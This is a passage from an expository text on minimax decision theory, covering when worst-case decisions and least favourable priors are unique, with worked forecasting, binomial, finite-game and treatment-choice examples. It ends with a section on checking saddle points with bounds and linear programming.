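Grand-Clément also proves a converse. For a compact, convex set of transition probabilities, the one-step method gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. A particular problem may still have equal values without s-rectangularity. For example, if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, the values are equal for any compact, convex set of rewards. The total is then linear in the rewards and also in how often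 the policy takes each action in each situation. Describing policies by these frequencies lets us apply the ordinary minimax theorem.

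## When is the worst-case decision unique?

The minimax theorems can guarantee that a worst-case decision exists, but there may be more than one. If the loss is strictly convex, the decision is unique with hardly any conditions on the prior set. For other losses, uniqueness can follow from a least favourable prior with only one Bayes decision, provided the maxmin and minmax values are equal.

### Strictly convex losses

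A function is *strictly convex* if the straight line joining any two points of its graph lies above the graph everywhere between them. Squared error is strictly convex in the decision. Absolute error, |s − a|, is convex but not strictly convex, because its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at a = s.

Write W(a) for the worst-case loss of a decision a, which is the supremum of L(P, a) over the priors P in Γ. Suppose that the decisions form a convex set, that expected loss is strictly convex in the decision under every prior in Γ, and that for each decision some prior in Γ attains the worst case. Then W is strictly convex too. To prove this, take two different decisions a and b and a number t strictly between 0 and 1. Let c be the mixture (1 − t)a + tb, and let Q be a prior that attains the worst case for c. Then

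W(c) = L(Q, c) < (1 − t)L(Q, a) + tL(Q, b) ≤ (1 − t)W(a) + tW(b).

If a and b were different worst-case decisions, W(a) and W(b) would both equal the minmax value. The decision halfway between them would then have a worst-case loss below the minmax value, which is impossible. So there is at most one worst-case decision.

For squared error, the same reasoning also limits how far a nearly optimal decision can be from the best one. Under every prior, expected loss is a² plus a straight line in a, so W(a) is a² plus a convex function. If a* is the worst-case decision and V is the minmax value, it follows that

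W(a) ≥ V + (a − a*)².

In the original forecasting game, where the chance of rain p lies between 0.2 and 0.7, V is 0.25 and a* is 0.5. Any forecast with a worst-case loss of at most 0.26 is therefore within 0.1 of 0.5.

The proof does not use a saddle point, equal values or a convex prior set, so it covers the forecaster who trusts one of two weather services, whose estimates are 0.2 and 0.7. That game has no saddle point, but 0.5 is the only worst-case forecast. The proof also covers the game whose payoff is the excess risk (a − p)², because that payoff is strictly convex in a. The only worst-case forecast in that game is 0.45.

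With finitely many states, it does not matter whether a prior in Γ attains the worst case, because we can add the limits of priors in Γ without changing any worst-case loss. The resulting set is closed, and some prior in it always attains the worst case. With infinitely many states, there may be no prior that attains the worst case. Suppose the state is a whole number n = 1, 2, 3, …, the decision is a number a from −1 to 1, and the loss is 1 − (1 − a²)/n. This loss is strictly convex in a, but W(a) is 1 for every a, because the loss approaches 1 as n grows.

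When the loss is strictly convex, randomising adds no further worst-case decisions. Jensen's inequality is then strict, so a random choice among different decisions has a higher expected loss under every prior than their average does, and therefore a higher worst-case loss.

### The rectangle property

The second argument starts from a result shown earlier. If the maxmin and minmax values both equal a finite number V, then any least favourable prior P* and any worst-case decision a* form a saddle point, and the loss of a* under P* is V. This is essentially Lemma 4.1 of Grünwald and Dawid.

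The saddle points are exactly the pairs of a least favourable prior and a worst-case decision. In a grid with a row for each such prior and a column for each such decision, every cell is a saddle point. This is the *rectangle property*, and it depends on the game being zero-sum. Two drivers who meet on a road, for example, are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

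The expected loss V of a* under P* is also the Bayes risk of P*, so *every worst-case decision is a Bayes decision under every least favourable prior*. If any least favourable prior has only one Bayes decision, there is therefore at most one worst-case decision, however many Bayes decisions other least favourable priors have. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) proves the corresponding result for quantum statistics, where the decision is a choice of measurement.

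This argument proves uniqueness for the die with a mean of 4.5 and logarithmic loss, even though the expected loss is not strictly convex in the whole forecast under every prior. If the die shows only 4 and 5, for example, the expected loss depends only on the probabilities that the forecast gives to those two faces. The maximum entropy distribution is least favourable, and its only Bayes forecast is the distribution itself, so it is the only worst-case forecast.

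A prior can have several Bayes decisions. Grünwald and Dawid call a loss *relatively strict* if every prior in Γ has a Bayes decision and any two Bayes decisions under the same prior have equal expected losses under each prior in Γ. If the loss is relatively strict and the game has a saddle point, every Bayes decision under a least favourable prior is a worst-case decision, so the decision maker can pick any of them.

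### Comparing the two arguments

| | Strictly convex loss | Single Bayes decision |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the loss | Strictly convex in the decision under every prior | One least favourable prior has a single Bayes decision |
| Condition on the priors | Some prior attains the worst case for each decision | Some prior attains the maxmin value |
| Equal maxmin and minmax values | Not needed | Needed |
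| Two weather services, squared error | Applies | Does not apply |
| Die with mean 4.5, logarithmic loss | Does not apply | Applies |
| p from 0.2 to 0.7, absolute error | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The example of the two weather services shows why the second argument works only when the maxmin and minmax values are equal. The less favourable of the two priors is 0.7, and its only Bayes forecast is 0.7, but the worst-case forecast is 0.5.

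The last row of the table shows that a worst-case decision can be unique even when neither argument applies. If the loss is the absolute error and p may be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected loss is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a = p + (1 − 2p)a.

This is a straight line in a, so it is not strictly convex. It is also the expected loss of a forecaster who says "rain" with probability a and loses 1 for a wrong answer. As in that game, every forecast is a Bayes forecast under the least favourable prior, p = 0.5, but only a = 0.5 guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.5.

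The rectangle property explains this result. A worst-case forecast must lose exactly 0.5 at p = 0.5 and no more than 0.5 at any other p in the range. For a fixed forecast a, expected loss is a straight line in p with slope 1 − 2a. Because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, the slope must be zero, so a = 0.5. If the range started at 0.5 and only extended upward, any forecast from 0.5 to 1 would be a worst-case forecast.

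### Observations of probability zero

When the decision is a rule for acting on data, changing the action it prescribes for an observation of probability zero does not change the expected loss. A normally distributed measurement takes any particular value with probability zero, so no Bayes rule for such data is strictly unique. At most, one can prove that any two Bayes rules agree except on a set of observations with probability zero.

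Delatte proves that Bayes rules for the same prior agree, except on observations with zero probability, when the loss is strictly convex, the actions form a compact convex set and the Bayes risk is finite. If two Bayes rules differed on a set of observations with positive probability under the data distribution implied by the prior, averaging their actions would lower the expected loss, which is impossible because both rules already minimize it. The rules can still differ on observations that have zero probability under this prior but are possible under others, and they can then have different risks.

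Suppose the state is 0, 1 or 2, every prior is allowed, and an alarm sounds exactly when the state is 2. The decision maker estimates the state and loses the squared error. The least favourable prior puts probability one half on each of 0 and 1. When there is no alarm, a Bayes rule for this prior announces 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.25. The alarm has probability zero under this prior, so a Bayes rule may announce anything after an alarm. One that announces 0 is still a Bayes rule, but it loses 4 when the state is 2.

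This problem does not arise when we estimate a normal mean θ from a measurement X with variance 1. For every θ, the density of X is positive everywhere, so the same sets of observations have probability zero under every prior. Two rules that differ only on such a set have the same risk at every θ.

Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1 and the loss is squared error. The least favourable prior gives −1 and 1 probability one half each, and its Bayes rule estimates θ by tanh(X). This rule's risk is about 0.450 at θ = ±1 and 0.394 at θ = 0. It is the only worst-case rule, apart from changes on a set of probability zero. The estimate X/2 has a higher risk of 0.5 at θ = ±1.

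Neither argument works when θ can be any real number, because there is no least favourable prior and a rule's risk may approach its supremum as θ grows without reaching it. Announcing X is still the only worst-case rule. Its risk is 1 everywhere, so any other worst-case rule would have a risk of at most 1 everywhere. By strict convexity, averaging the two rules' answers would then give a risk below 1 at every θ. This is impossible because announcing X is *admissible*, meaning no other rule has a risk at least as low at every θ and lower at some θ.

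Uniqueness is especially easy to prove for a Bayes rule with the same risk in every state. *A simple minimax estimator for quantum states* (2012) gives the proof in two steps. First, the largest risk of any other rule is at least its average risk under the prior. Second, if the Bayes rule is unique, this average is greater than the Bayes rule's average risk, which equals its largest risk because its risk is constant.

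*Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (Ghandali, 2026) uses a symmetry argument of this kind. The data are a network whose members belong to hidden communities of equal size, and the task is to estimate, under squared error loss, whether each pair of members belongs to the same community. Renumbering the members can turn any equal division into any other, so the Bayes rule under a uniform prior has the same risk for every such division. It is therefore the only worst-case rule for communities of equal size.

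### A Bayes forecast with a worse guarantee

Grünwald and Dawid give an example in which changing a forecast at two points ruins its guarantee. The outcome x is a real number, and Γ contains every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, including discrete ones. The forecaster announces a probability density q and loses −log q(x). The standard normal density has the loss

½ log(2π) + ½x².

The standard normal density has the same expected loss, ½ log(2π) + ½ or about 1.419, under every prior in Γ, because x² averages 1 under each of them. It is therefore an equaliser. It is also a Bayes forecast under the standard normal distribution, which belongs to Γ, so it is a worst-case forecast.

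Halving the standard normal density at only the two points x = 1 and x = −1 does not affect any integral, so the altered function is still a density of the standard normal distribution and still a Bayes forecast under it. But Γ also contains the distribution that gives 1 and −1 probability one half each. Under that distribution, the change adds log 2, about 0.693, to the loss. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 2.112, so the altered density is no longer a worst-case forecast.

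According to Grünwald and Dawid, the worst-case forecasts in this game are exactly the densities that are nowhere below the usual normal density. They can exceed it only on a set that has probability zero under the normal distribution. If Γ contained only distributions with densities, single points would have probability zero, so the altered forecast would have the same guarantee as the original. So whether two forecasts count as the same depends on all the priors in Γ, not only the least favourable one.

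### Uniqueness of the least favourable prior

A unique worst-case decision does not imply a unique least favourable prior. The prior is unique if Γ is convex and the Bayes risk H is *strictly concave*, meaning that its graph lies above the straight line between any two of its points, except at the ends. If two different priors both had the largest Bayes risk, a mixture of them would have a larger one. In the forecasting game with squared error, H is p(1 − p), which is strictly concave, so 0.5 is the only least favourable prior.

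Strict concavity depends on whether different priors can share a Bayes decision. Let P be the mixture of P₁ and P₂ with weights 1 − t and t, where t is strictly between 0 and 1, and let a be a Bayes decision under P. If the Bayes risks are finite, then

H(P) = (1 − t)L(P₁, a) + tL(P₂, a) ≥ (1 − t)H(P₁) + tH(P₂).

The two sides are equal only if a is a Bayes decision under both P₁ and P₂. So if every prior has a Bayes decision and no two priors share one, the Bayes risk is strictly concave.

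Logarithmic loss and the Brier score both meet this condition, because the only Bayes forecast under a prior is the prior itself. The two distributions found earlier for the die with mean 4.5 are therefore the unique least favourable priors for their losses. A loss of 1 for a wrong answer does not meet the condition, because "rain" is the Bayes decision at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, and the Bayes risk is a straight line between them. The least favourable prior can still be unique under this loss. When p ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, for example, it is unique because the Bayes risk has a single peak at 0.5.

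When the maxmin and minmax values are equal, the rectangle property implies that any worst-case decision is Bayes under every least favourable prior. So if no two priors share a Bayes decision, there can be only one least favourable prior. This argument does not require Γ to be convex.

### Tweedie's formula and the normal mean

Without data, the Bayes decision under squared error is the mean of the prior, so all priors with the same mean share it. Delatte proves that different priors never share a Bayes rule once there is a normal measurement X of θ with variance 1. Let φ be the standard normal density. If θ has the prior P, the density of X is

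m(x) = ∫ φ(x − θ) dP(θ).

The derivative of φ(x − θ) with respect to x is (θ − x)φ(x − θ). Differentiating m therefore gives

m′(x) = ∫ (θ − x)φ(x − θ) dP(θ) = m(x)[δ(x) − x],

where δ(x) is the average of θ given X = x, which is the Bayes estimate under squared error. Rearranging gives *Tweedie's formula*:

δ(x) = x + m′(x)/m(x).

For the prior N(0, τ²), m′(x)/m(x) is −x/(1 + τ²), which gives the Bayes rule found earlier. For the prior that gives −1 and 1 equal probability, m′(x)/m(x) is tanh(x) − x, so the estimate is tanh(x).

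Suppose now that two priors have the same Bayes rule.

1. By Tweedie's formula, m′/m is the same for both priors. This ratio is the derivative of log m, so the two values of log m differ by a constant, and one density is a constant multiple of the other.
2. Both densities integrate to 1, so the constant is 1 and the densities are equal.
3. X is the sum of θ and an independent normal error. The *characteristic function* of a random variable, which is the average of exp(iuX) as a function of u, determines its distribution. For a sum of independent variables, it is the product of their characteristic functions. The error contributes the factor exp(−u²/2), which is never zero, so dividing by it gives the characteristic function of θ. The density of X therefore determines the prior, and the two priors are the same.

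The Bayes risk is therefore strictly concave, so a convex set of priors contains at most one least favourable prior for this problem. The Bayes rule under that prior is also unique, apart from changes on a set of probability zero. For example, if the set contains all priors under which θ² averages at most 1, the only saddle point is the prior N(0, 1) paired with the rule X/2.

If θ is known to lie between −m and m, a least favourable prior exists and is therefore unique. According to *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013), this prior has at least three support points when m is above 1.05.

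Uniqueness also makes approximate solutions easier to interpret. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, compute priors whose Bayes risk is close to the maxmin value. When the least favourable prior is unique, any sequence of priors whose Bayes risks approach the maximum must converge to it. The priors on a bounded interval form a compact set and the Bayes risk is continuous, so a sequence that did not converge to it would have a subsequence converging to a second least favourable prior. If there were several least favourable priors, the approximations could move between them as they improved. Montiel Olea and Zubova prove that their approximate priors are close to the least favourable one, and that the corresponding rules approach the worst-case rule uniformly on any bounded range of data.

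Tweedie's formula is specific to squared error. For the loss |a − θ|ᵏ with even k ≥ 4, Delatte sketches a similar proof, in which a differential equation of order k − 1 links the density of X to the Bayes rule. Delatte expects strict concavity to hold for every k above 1 but does not prove it. For absolute error, k = 1, even the uniqueness of the Bayes rule would need a separate argument.

Delatte remarks that few general uniqueness results are available beyond such restrictive conditions. One obstacle is that different priors often have the same Bayes rule. For example, when a coin's chance of heads is estimated from the number of heads in n tosses, the Bayes estimate under squared error depends on the prior only through the averages of the first n + 1 powers of that chance. Many priors share these averages, so the Bayes risk is not strictly concave.

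## How can there be several worst-case decisions or several least favourable priors?

A game can have several least favourable priors and several worst-case decisions, and a least favourable prior can have several Bayes decisions. The worst-case rule leaves the decision maker with a choice only when there are several worst-case decisions.

### Many Bayes decisions, one worst-case decision

A forecaster says "rain" or "no rain" and loses 1 for a wrong answer. If the probability of rain, p, can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, the least favourable prior is p = 0.5. Every way of randomising between the two answers is a Bayes decision under that prior, but only a fair coin is a worst-case decision, so finding the least favourable prior is not enough to find the worst-case decision.

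A prior close to the least favourable one doesn't help either. Suppose a numerical search stops at p = 0.499, where the Bayes risk is 0.499, close to its maximum. The only Bayes decision there is "no rain", whose loss can reach 0.7. At p = 0.501 it is "rain", whose loss can reach 0.8. With squared error and numerical forecasts, the same error in p barely raises the worst-case loss.

### Many least favourable priors, one worst-case decision

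Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and a statistician estimates θ from the number of heads X in n tosses. The loss is squared error and every prior is allowed. The rule

(X + √n/2)/(n + √n)

has the same risk, 1/[4(1 + √n)²], for every θ. It is also the Bayes rule under the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2), whose density is proportional to [θ(1 − θ)] raised to the power √n/2 − 1. It is therefore a worst-case rule, and the only one because squared error is strictly convex.

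With one toss, the rule estimates θ as 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. Its risk is

θ(θ − 3/4)² + (1 − θ)(θ − 1/4)² = 1/16,

because the terms in θ, θ² and θ³ cancel.

The least favourable prior is not unique. Under any prior, the Bayes estimate after x heads is the average of θˣ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ divided by the average of θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying out the brackets gives no power of θ above n + 1, so the estimate depends only on the first n + 1 *moments* of the prior, which are the averages of θ, θ², …, θⁿ⁺¹, as Hoff (2013) points out in *Minimax estimation*. Any prior that shares these moments with the Beta prior has the same Bayes rule, and therefore the same Bayes risk, so it is also least favourable.

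For one toss, the prior needs an average θ of 1/2 and an average θ² of 3/8, which means a variance of 1/8. Three such priors are:

| Prior for θ | Estimate after heads | Chance that θ exceeds 0.9 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.146 or 0.854, equally likely | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

No other priors are least favourable. By the rectangle property, the worst-case rule must be Bayes under every least favourable prior, and its estimates determine the moments. An estimate of 3/4 after heads means that the average of θ² is three quarters of the average of θ, and an estimate of 1/4 after tails means that the average of θ(1 − θ) is one quarter of the average of 1 − θ. The only solution is an average of 1/2 for θ and 3/8 for θ². Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989), in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the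 Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, give formulas that recover the moments from the estimates for any number of tosses. They also confirm a conjecture that the Bayes estimator under a Beta prior is Bayes under priors on finitely many points, and note that there are uncountably many such priors.

The statistician can use any of these priors to find the rule. The last column of the table is a reason not to treat the updated prior as a belief about the coin, since the three priors differ in everything except the estimate they give.

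### Several worst-case decisions

Suppose there are two states and every prior is allowed. Decision A has a loss of 1 in both states, while decision B has a loss of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Both have a worst-case loss of 1, and so does any random choice between them. But B *dominates* A, meaning that its loss is never higher and is sometimes lower. The worst-case rule still ranks them equally because the least favourable prior puts probability 1 on the second state, where A and B have the same loss.

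This kind of tie cannot occur with finitely many states if Γ is closed and every prior in it gives each state a positive probability. B then has a lower expected loss than A under every prior in Γ. If Q is a prior in Γ that is worst for B, then B's worst-case loss is L(Q, B), which is less than L(Q, A) and so less than A's worst-case loss. For example, if the second state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, A's expected loss can still be 1, but B's is at most 0.7.

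### Ties are rare among finite games

In a finite game, a matrix lists the loss for each pair of pure strategies, and both players may randomise. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, found how the two players' sets of optimal strategies constrain each other. Let X be one player's set of optimal strategies and X₁ the smallest face of the simplex of randomised strategies that contains X. Let Y and Y₁ be the same for the other player. Then

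dim X₁ − dim X = dim Y₁ − dim Y.

The dimension of X₁ is one less than the number of pure strategies that appear in at least one of the player's optimal strategies.

A game from ProofWiki's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Game with Multiple Solutions* illustrates the theorem. The adversary chooses the state, and the decision maker chooses one of three decisions.

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
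| Loss in state 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Loss in state 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If state 1 has probability p, the expected losses are 4 − 3p, 2 and 1 + 3p. The smallest is 2 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3 and lower otherwise, so every p in that range is least favourable. Decision 2 is the only worst-case decision. The adversary uses two pure strategies and has a one-dimensional set of optimal strategies, which gives (2 − 1) − 1 = 0. The decision maker uses one pure strategy and has a single optimal strategy, which gives (1 − 1) − 0 = 0.

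If both players have a unique optimal strategy, dim X and dim Y are zero, so both players use the same number of pure strategies. In the game in the table, one player uses two pure strategies and the other uses one, so at least one of them has more than one optimal strategy.

Shapley and colleagues also prove that the matrices of a given size that have a unique solution form an open and dense set. Any matrix is arbitrarily close to one with a unique solution, and a small enough change to such a matrix keeps its solution unique. In the table, raising the loss of decision 2 in state 2 from 2 to 2.1 makes the solution unique. The least favourable prior is then p = 0.355, and the decision maker chooses decision 3 with probability 0.032 and decision 2 otherwise.

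The proof implies that almost every matrix has a unique solution. If a player has two optimal strategies, the difference between them solves a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the matrix, and this forces certain determinants to be zero. A determinant is a polynomial in the entries, and the set of points where a nonzero polynomial is zero has zero volume. So a matrix whose entries are independent draws from continuous distributions has a unique solution with probability one.

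### Why structured problems escape the theorem

In real decision problems, the entries of the matrix rarely vary independently. Suppose the forecaster who must say "rain" or "no rain" first sees an instrument that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the weather. The forecaster then has four plans, because either forecast can follow each reading.

| Plan | Expected loss if it rains | Expected loss if it stays dry |
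|---|---|---|
| Always "rain" | 0 | 1 |
| Always "no rain" | 1 | 0 |
| "Rain" only after a 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Rain" only after a 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Following the instrument, doing the opposite and tossing a fair coin between the first two plans are all worst-case decisions. A typical small change to the eight entries would leave only one worst-case decision. But the entries come from four losses, one for each answer in each kind of weather. Changing those losses slightly leaves the last two rows equal, because each is still the average of the first two. Only an instrument that carried some information about the weather would make these two rows differ.

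The theorem's conclusion can also fail when there are infinitely many strategies. In a game equivalent to an example from Shapley and colleagues, the adversary hides a prize in one of infinitely many boxes. The decision maker can stay out and lose nothing, or pay a fee to open one box and gain 1 if the prize is inside. The fees are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

The adversary must not hide the prize in any box with a probability above that box's fee, because opening the box would be profitable. The probabilities, like the fees, add up to 1, so they must equal the fees, and the least favourable prior is unique. Staying out is also the only worst-case decision. To be sure of breaking even while opening boxes, the decision maker would have to open all of them with equal probability, which is impossible with infinitely many boxes.

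Now suppose the decision maker receives a tiny payment ε for staying out. Each probability can then exceed its fee by up to ε, so there are many least favourable priors. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can therefore destroy uniqueness, which cannot happen in a finite game.

### Infinitely many rules for choosing a treatment

Ties matter more in the treatment-choice problem, because the tied rules recommend different actions. A policy maker decides what fraction of a population should receive a new policy. A study elsewhere gives an estimate Y, which is normal with mean μ and known variance σ². The policy's effect τ in the target population may differ from μ by up to k, so even unlimited data from the study would narrow τ only to an interval, a situation economists call *partial identification*. The loss is regret, which is τ times the fraction left untreated if τ is positive and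 |τ| times the fraction treated if τ is negative. The adversary may choose any prior on μ and τ that respects the limit k.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret in a large class of such problems if partial identification is severe enough. In this version, that means k is greater than σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ.

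To see where the condition comes from, suppose the adversary sets μ = 0 and tosses a fair coin between τ = k and τ = −k. The estimate Y has the same distribution either way, so the data are useless. Let g(μ) be the average fraction treated when the study's effect is μ. Every rule then has an expected regret of

½k[1 − g(0)] + ½k g(0) = k/2.

So every rule is Bayes under this prior, and the maxmin value is at least k/2. A rule guarantees k/2 exactly if, for every μ,

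(k + μ)[1 − g(μ)] ≤ k/2 and (k − μ)g(μ) ≤ k/2.

At μ = 0, the two inequalities imply g(0) = 1/2. Both left-hand sides then equal k/2 at μ = 0 and cannot exceed k/2 on either side of that point, so their slopes there must be zero. Therefore g must have slope 1/(2k) at μ = 0.

The obvious rule is to treat everyone if Y is positive and no one otherwise. Its slope at μ = 0 is 1/(σ√(2π)), which is too steep when k is above σ√(π/2). The policy maker can flatten the slope by treating a fraction of the population that rises gradually with Y, and there are many ways to do that. One is a smooth rule that Jörg Stoye had found in 2012, which treats the fraction Φ(Y/√(2k²/π − σ²)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Montiel Olea and colleagues add a linear rule. It treats no one if Y is below −ρ and everyone if Y is above ρ, and the fraction rises in a straight line in between. The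 number ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k[2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1].

Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal, because the inequalities above are linear in g.

The table gives the fractions treated for σ = 1 and k = 2, where ρ is about 1.88.

| Estimate Y | Treat if Y is positive | Smooth rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
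| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |

The simple rule is only slightly worse here, but its worst-case regret approaches twice the optimum as k grows relative to σ.

If k is below σ√(π/2), the simple rule is the only optimal one. With σ = k = 1, the adversary's best prior puts probability 1/2 on each of (μ, τ) = (0.13, 1.13) and (−0.13, −1.13). The estimate is now somewhat informative about the sign of τ, so this prior has only one Bayes rule.

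### The same problem with a smaller prior set

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem with a restricted prior set Γ. The study's effect μ is m or −m with equal probability, where m is known, and Γ allows any distribution of τ within k of μ. If (m + k)/(2k) is at least Φ(m/σ), the simple rule is the only optimal one. Otherwise, a rule is optimal if and only if it treats a fraction (k + m)/(2k) on average when μ = m and (k − m)/(2k) on average when μ = −m.

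With σ = 1, k = 2 and m = 1, these fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. Two equations cannot determine a whole function of Y, so infinitely many rules qualify. One of them treats 86.6% of the population if Y is positive and 13.4% if it is negative.

The least favourable prior again makes the data useless. When μ = 1, it makes τ equal to 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, so the mean of τ is zero. When μ = −1, it reverses the signs. Since the expected effect is zero for every value of Y, every rule has the same expected regret, 0.75.

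In this example, a policy maker who solves the problem only after seeing the data gets a unique answer, which is to treat 75% if Y is positive and 25% if it is negative. But judged before the data are seen, that rule has a worst-case regret of 0.99.

### Later results on treatment choice

Ties disappear when enough data would reveal the effects. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (Joo, 2025) considers a trial that compares several treatments directly. The least favourable prior has one point for each treatment, at which that treatment is best. The data help tell these points apart, and the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is unique and does not randomise.

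Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, extend the analysis to large samples whose distribution need not be normal. They let k shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, because if k stayed fixed as the sample grew, sampling error would vanish and too many rules would share the same limiting worst-case regret. In the simplest case, the condition involving √(π/2) reappears. When the interval for τ is not symmetric, they find one optimal rule that randomises under severe partial identification. They are confident that infinitely many others exist, but do not prove it. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, apply related results to an imagined policy experiment in a boundary discontinuity design, which compares units on either side of a boundary.

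Such ties don't matter to someone whose preferences the criterion fully describes, because that person is indifferent between the tied rules. But a policy maker who asks for advice may be puzzled to receive two answers. In an empirical example used by Montiel Olea and colleagues (k = 18.75 and σ = 3.9), a policy maker with an estimate of 18.75 would treat everyone under the linear rule and 90% under the smooth rule. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, stresses that a worst-case guarantee applies to the procedure, averaged over possible samples, and not to the recommendation from a particular sample. Two procedures with the same guarantee can therefore give different recommendations from the same data.

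### Choosing among tied decisions

The least controversial way to break a tie is to discard dominated decisions and keep the rest, which are called *admissible*. This selects B over A in the two-state example. A unique worst-case decision is always admissible, because any decision that dominated it would have at least as good a guarantee, so the worst-case decision would not be unique.

When Γ does not contain every prior, it makes sense to compare decisions by their expected losses under the priors in Γ instead of their losses in each state. Suppose the loss is absolute error and the chance of rain, p, lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Every forecast from 0.5 to 1 is then a worst-case decision, and all of them are admissible, because a higher forecast has a smaller loss if it rains and a larger loss if it stays dry. But there is no good reason to choose any forecast other than 1, which has the lowest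 expected loss under every prior in Γ except p = 0.5, where all forecasts tie.

Admissibility does not narrow the choice of rule in the treatment problem, where Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible. If μ lies between −k and k, the effect τ may be positive or negative. A rule that treated more people on average than another at such a μ would do better for positive τ and worse for negative τ. So a dominating rule would have to treat the same average fraction as the rule it dominates at every μ in that interval. With normal data, two rules that treat the same average fraction throughout the interval are identical except on a set of data with probability zero.

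A *lexicographic* refinement ranks decisions by worst-case loss first and uses a second criterion only to break exact ties. Similarly, in classical hypothesis testing, the tester first limits the probability of a false alarm and then maximises the probability of detecting a real effect. But under a lexicographic refinement, a tiny difference in the first criterion outweighs any difference in the second. If decision A lost 0.999 in both states instead of 1, it would become the only worst-case decision, although B would lose 0.999 less in the first state and only 0.001 more in the second. The decision maker can avoid this by applying the second criterion to all decisions whose guarantee is close to the best, but then has to specify how close it must be.

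The second criterion could be expected loss under a *secondary prior*, a single prior that the decision maker finds plausible but does not trust enough to rely on alone. B has lower expected loss than A under any secondary prior that gives the first state a positive probability. In the treatment problem, the policy maker could put a prior on μ alone and keep the worst case over τ. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide combine average and worst-case risk in this way in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, but they use the combination as the main criterion, not to break ties.

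For σ = 1 and k = 2, such a prior would tend to favour the linear rule over the smooth one. Both rules have a worst-case regret of 1 at μ = 0, but at μ = 3 the worst-case regret is 0.09 for the linear rule and 0.15 for the smooth rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the linear rule is at least as good as the smooth rule at every μ for a wide range of values of k and σ, but not for all values.

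They select the linear rule for a different reason: it randomises least. Treating a random fraction of a population can be inconvenient and may seem unfair. The smooth rule always randomises, whereas the linear rule does so only when Y is between −ρ and ρ. This is the narrowest range among optimal rules whose treated fraction is a symmetric distribution function of Y that rises fastest at zero, because a narrower range would make g too steep at μ = 0. Since ρ is less than k, the linear rule also never randomises when the estimated interval for τ, [Y − k, Y + k], lies entirely on one side of zero.

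If randomising has a real drawback, however, the loss should include it. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, under some conditions and within a suitable class of rules, the linear rule also minimises worst-case regret when the loss includes the same penalty for every randomised assignment.

In some problems the worst-case criterion does not rule out any decision rule. If the policy maker used welfare instead of regret, and both the old and the new policy could turn out arbitrarily badly, every rule would typically be optimal. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the object of interest* (2026) finds the same for regret in some cases where the policy maker cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, because nature can push the regret of any rule arbitrarily close to the largest possible value. In such problems the choice would depend entirely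 on the tie-breaker, so it is better to reconsider the loss or narrow the prior set.

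## How is a saddle point found and checked?

Finding a saddle point can take a lot of computation, but checking one requires only a lower bound and an upper bound on the value of the game. The same check works for approximate solutions and for solutions found by guessing.

### Bounds from any prior and any decision

For any prior P in Γ and any decision a, the Bayes risk H(P) and the worst-case loss W(a) satisfy

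H(P) ≤ maxmin value ≤ minmax value ≤ W(a).

The guarantee of a is worse than the best possible guarantee by at most the gap W(a) − H(P), and the Bayes risk of P is below the maxmin value by at most the same gap. If the gap is zero, (P, a) is a saddle point, because L(P, a) lies between H(P) and W(a). The bounds H(P) and W(a) together form a *certificate*, which anyone can check without knowing how P and a were found and without assuming convexity or compactness.

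For example, suppose a decision maker must guess which of three states is true and loses 1 for a wrong guess. The decision maker knows only that state 1 has probability at most 0.2, and may randomise, guessing the states with probabilities z = (z₁, z₂, z₃).

The uniform guess is wrong with probability 2/3 whatever the prior, so the value is at most 2/3. Under the prior (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the best guess is state 2, which is wrong with probability 0.5, so the value is at least 0.5. The gap between these bounds is about 0.167.

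### Linear programming

When there are finitely many states and decisions and linear inequalities define the prior set, a linear program finds the exact solution. In the example, let t be the probability of the likeliest state, so that the Bayes risk is 1 − t. The adversary's program is to

maximise 1 − t
subject to p₁ ≤ t, p₂ ≤ t, p₃ ≤ t, p₁ ≤ 0.2, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and all pᵢ ≥ 0.

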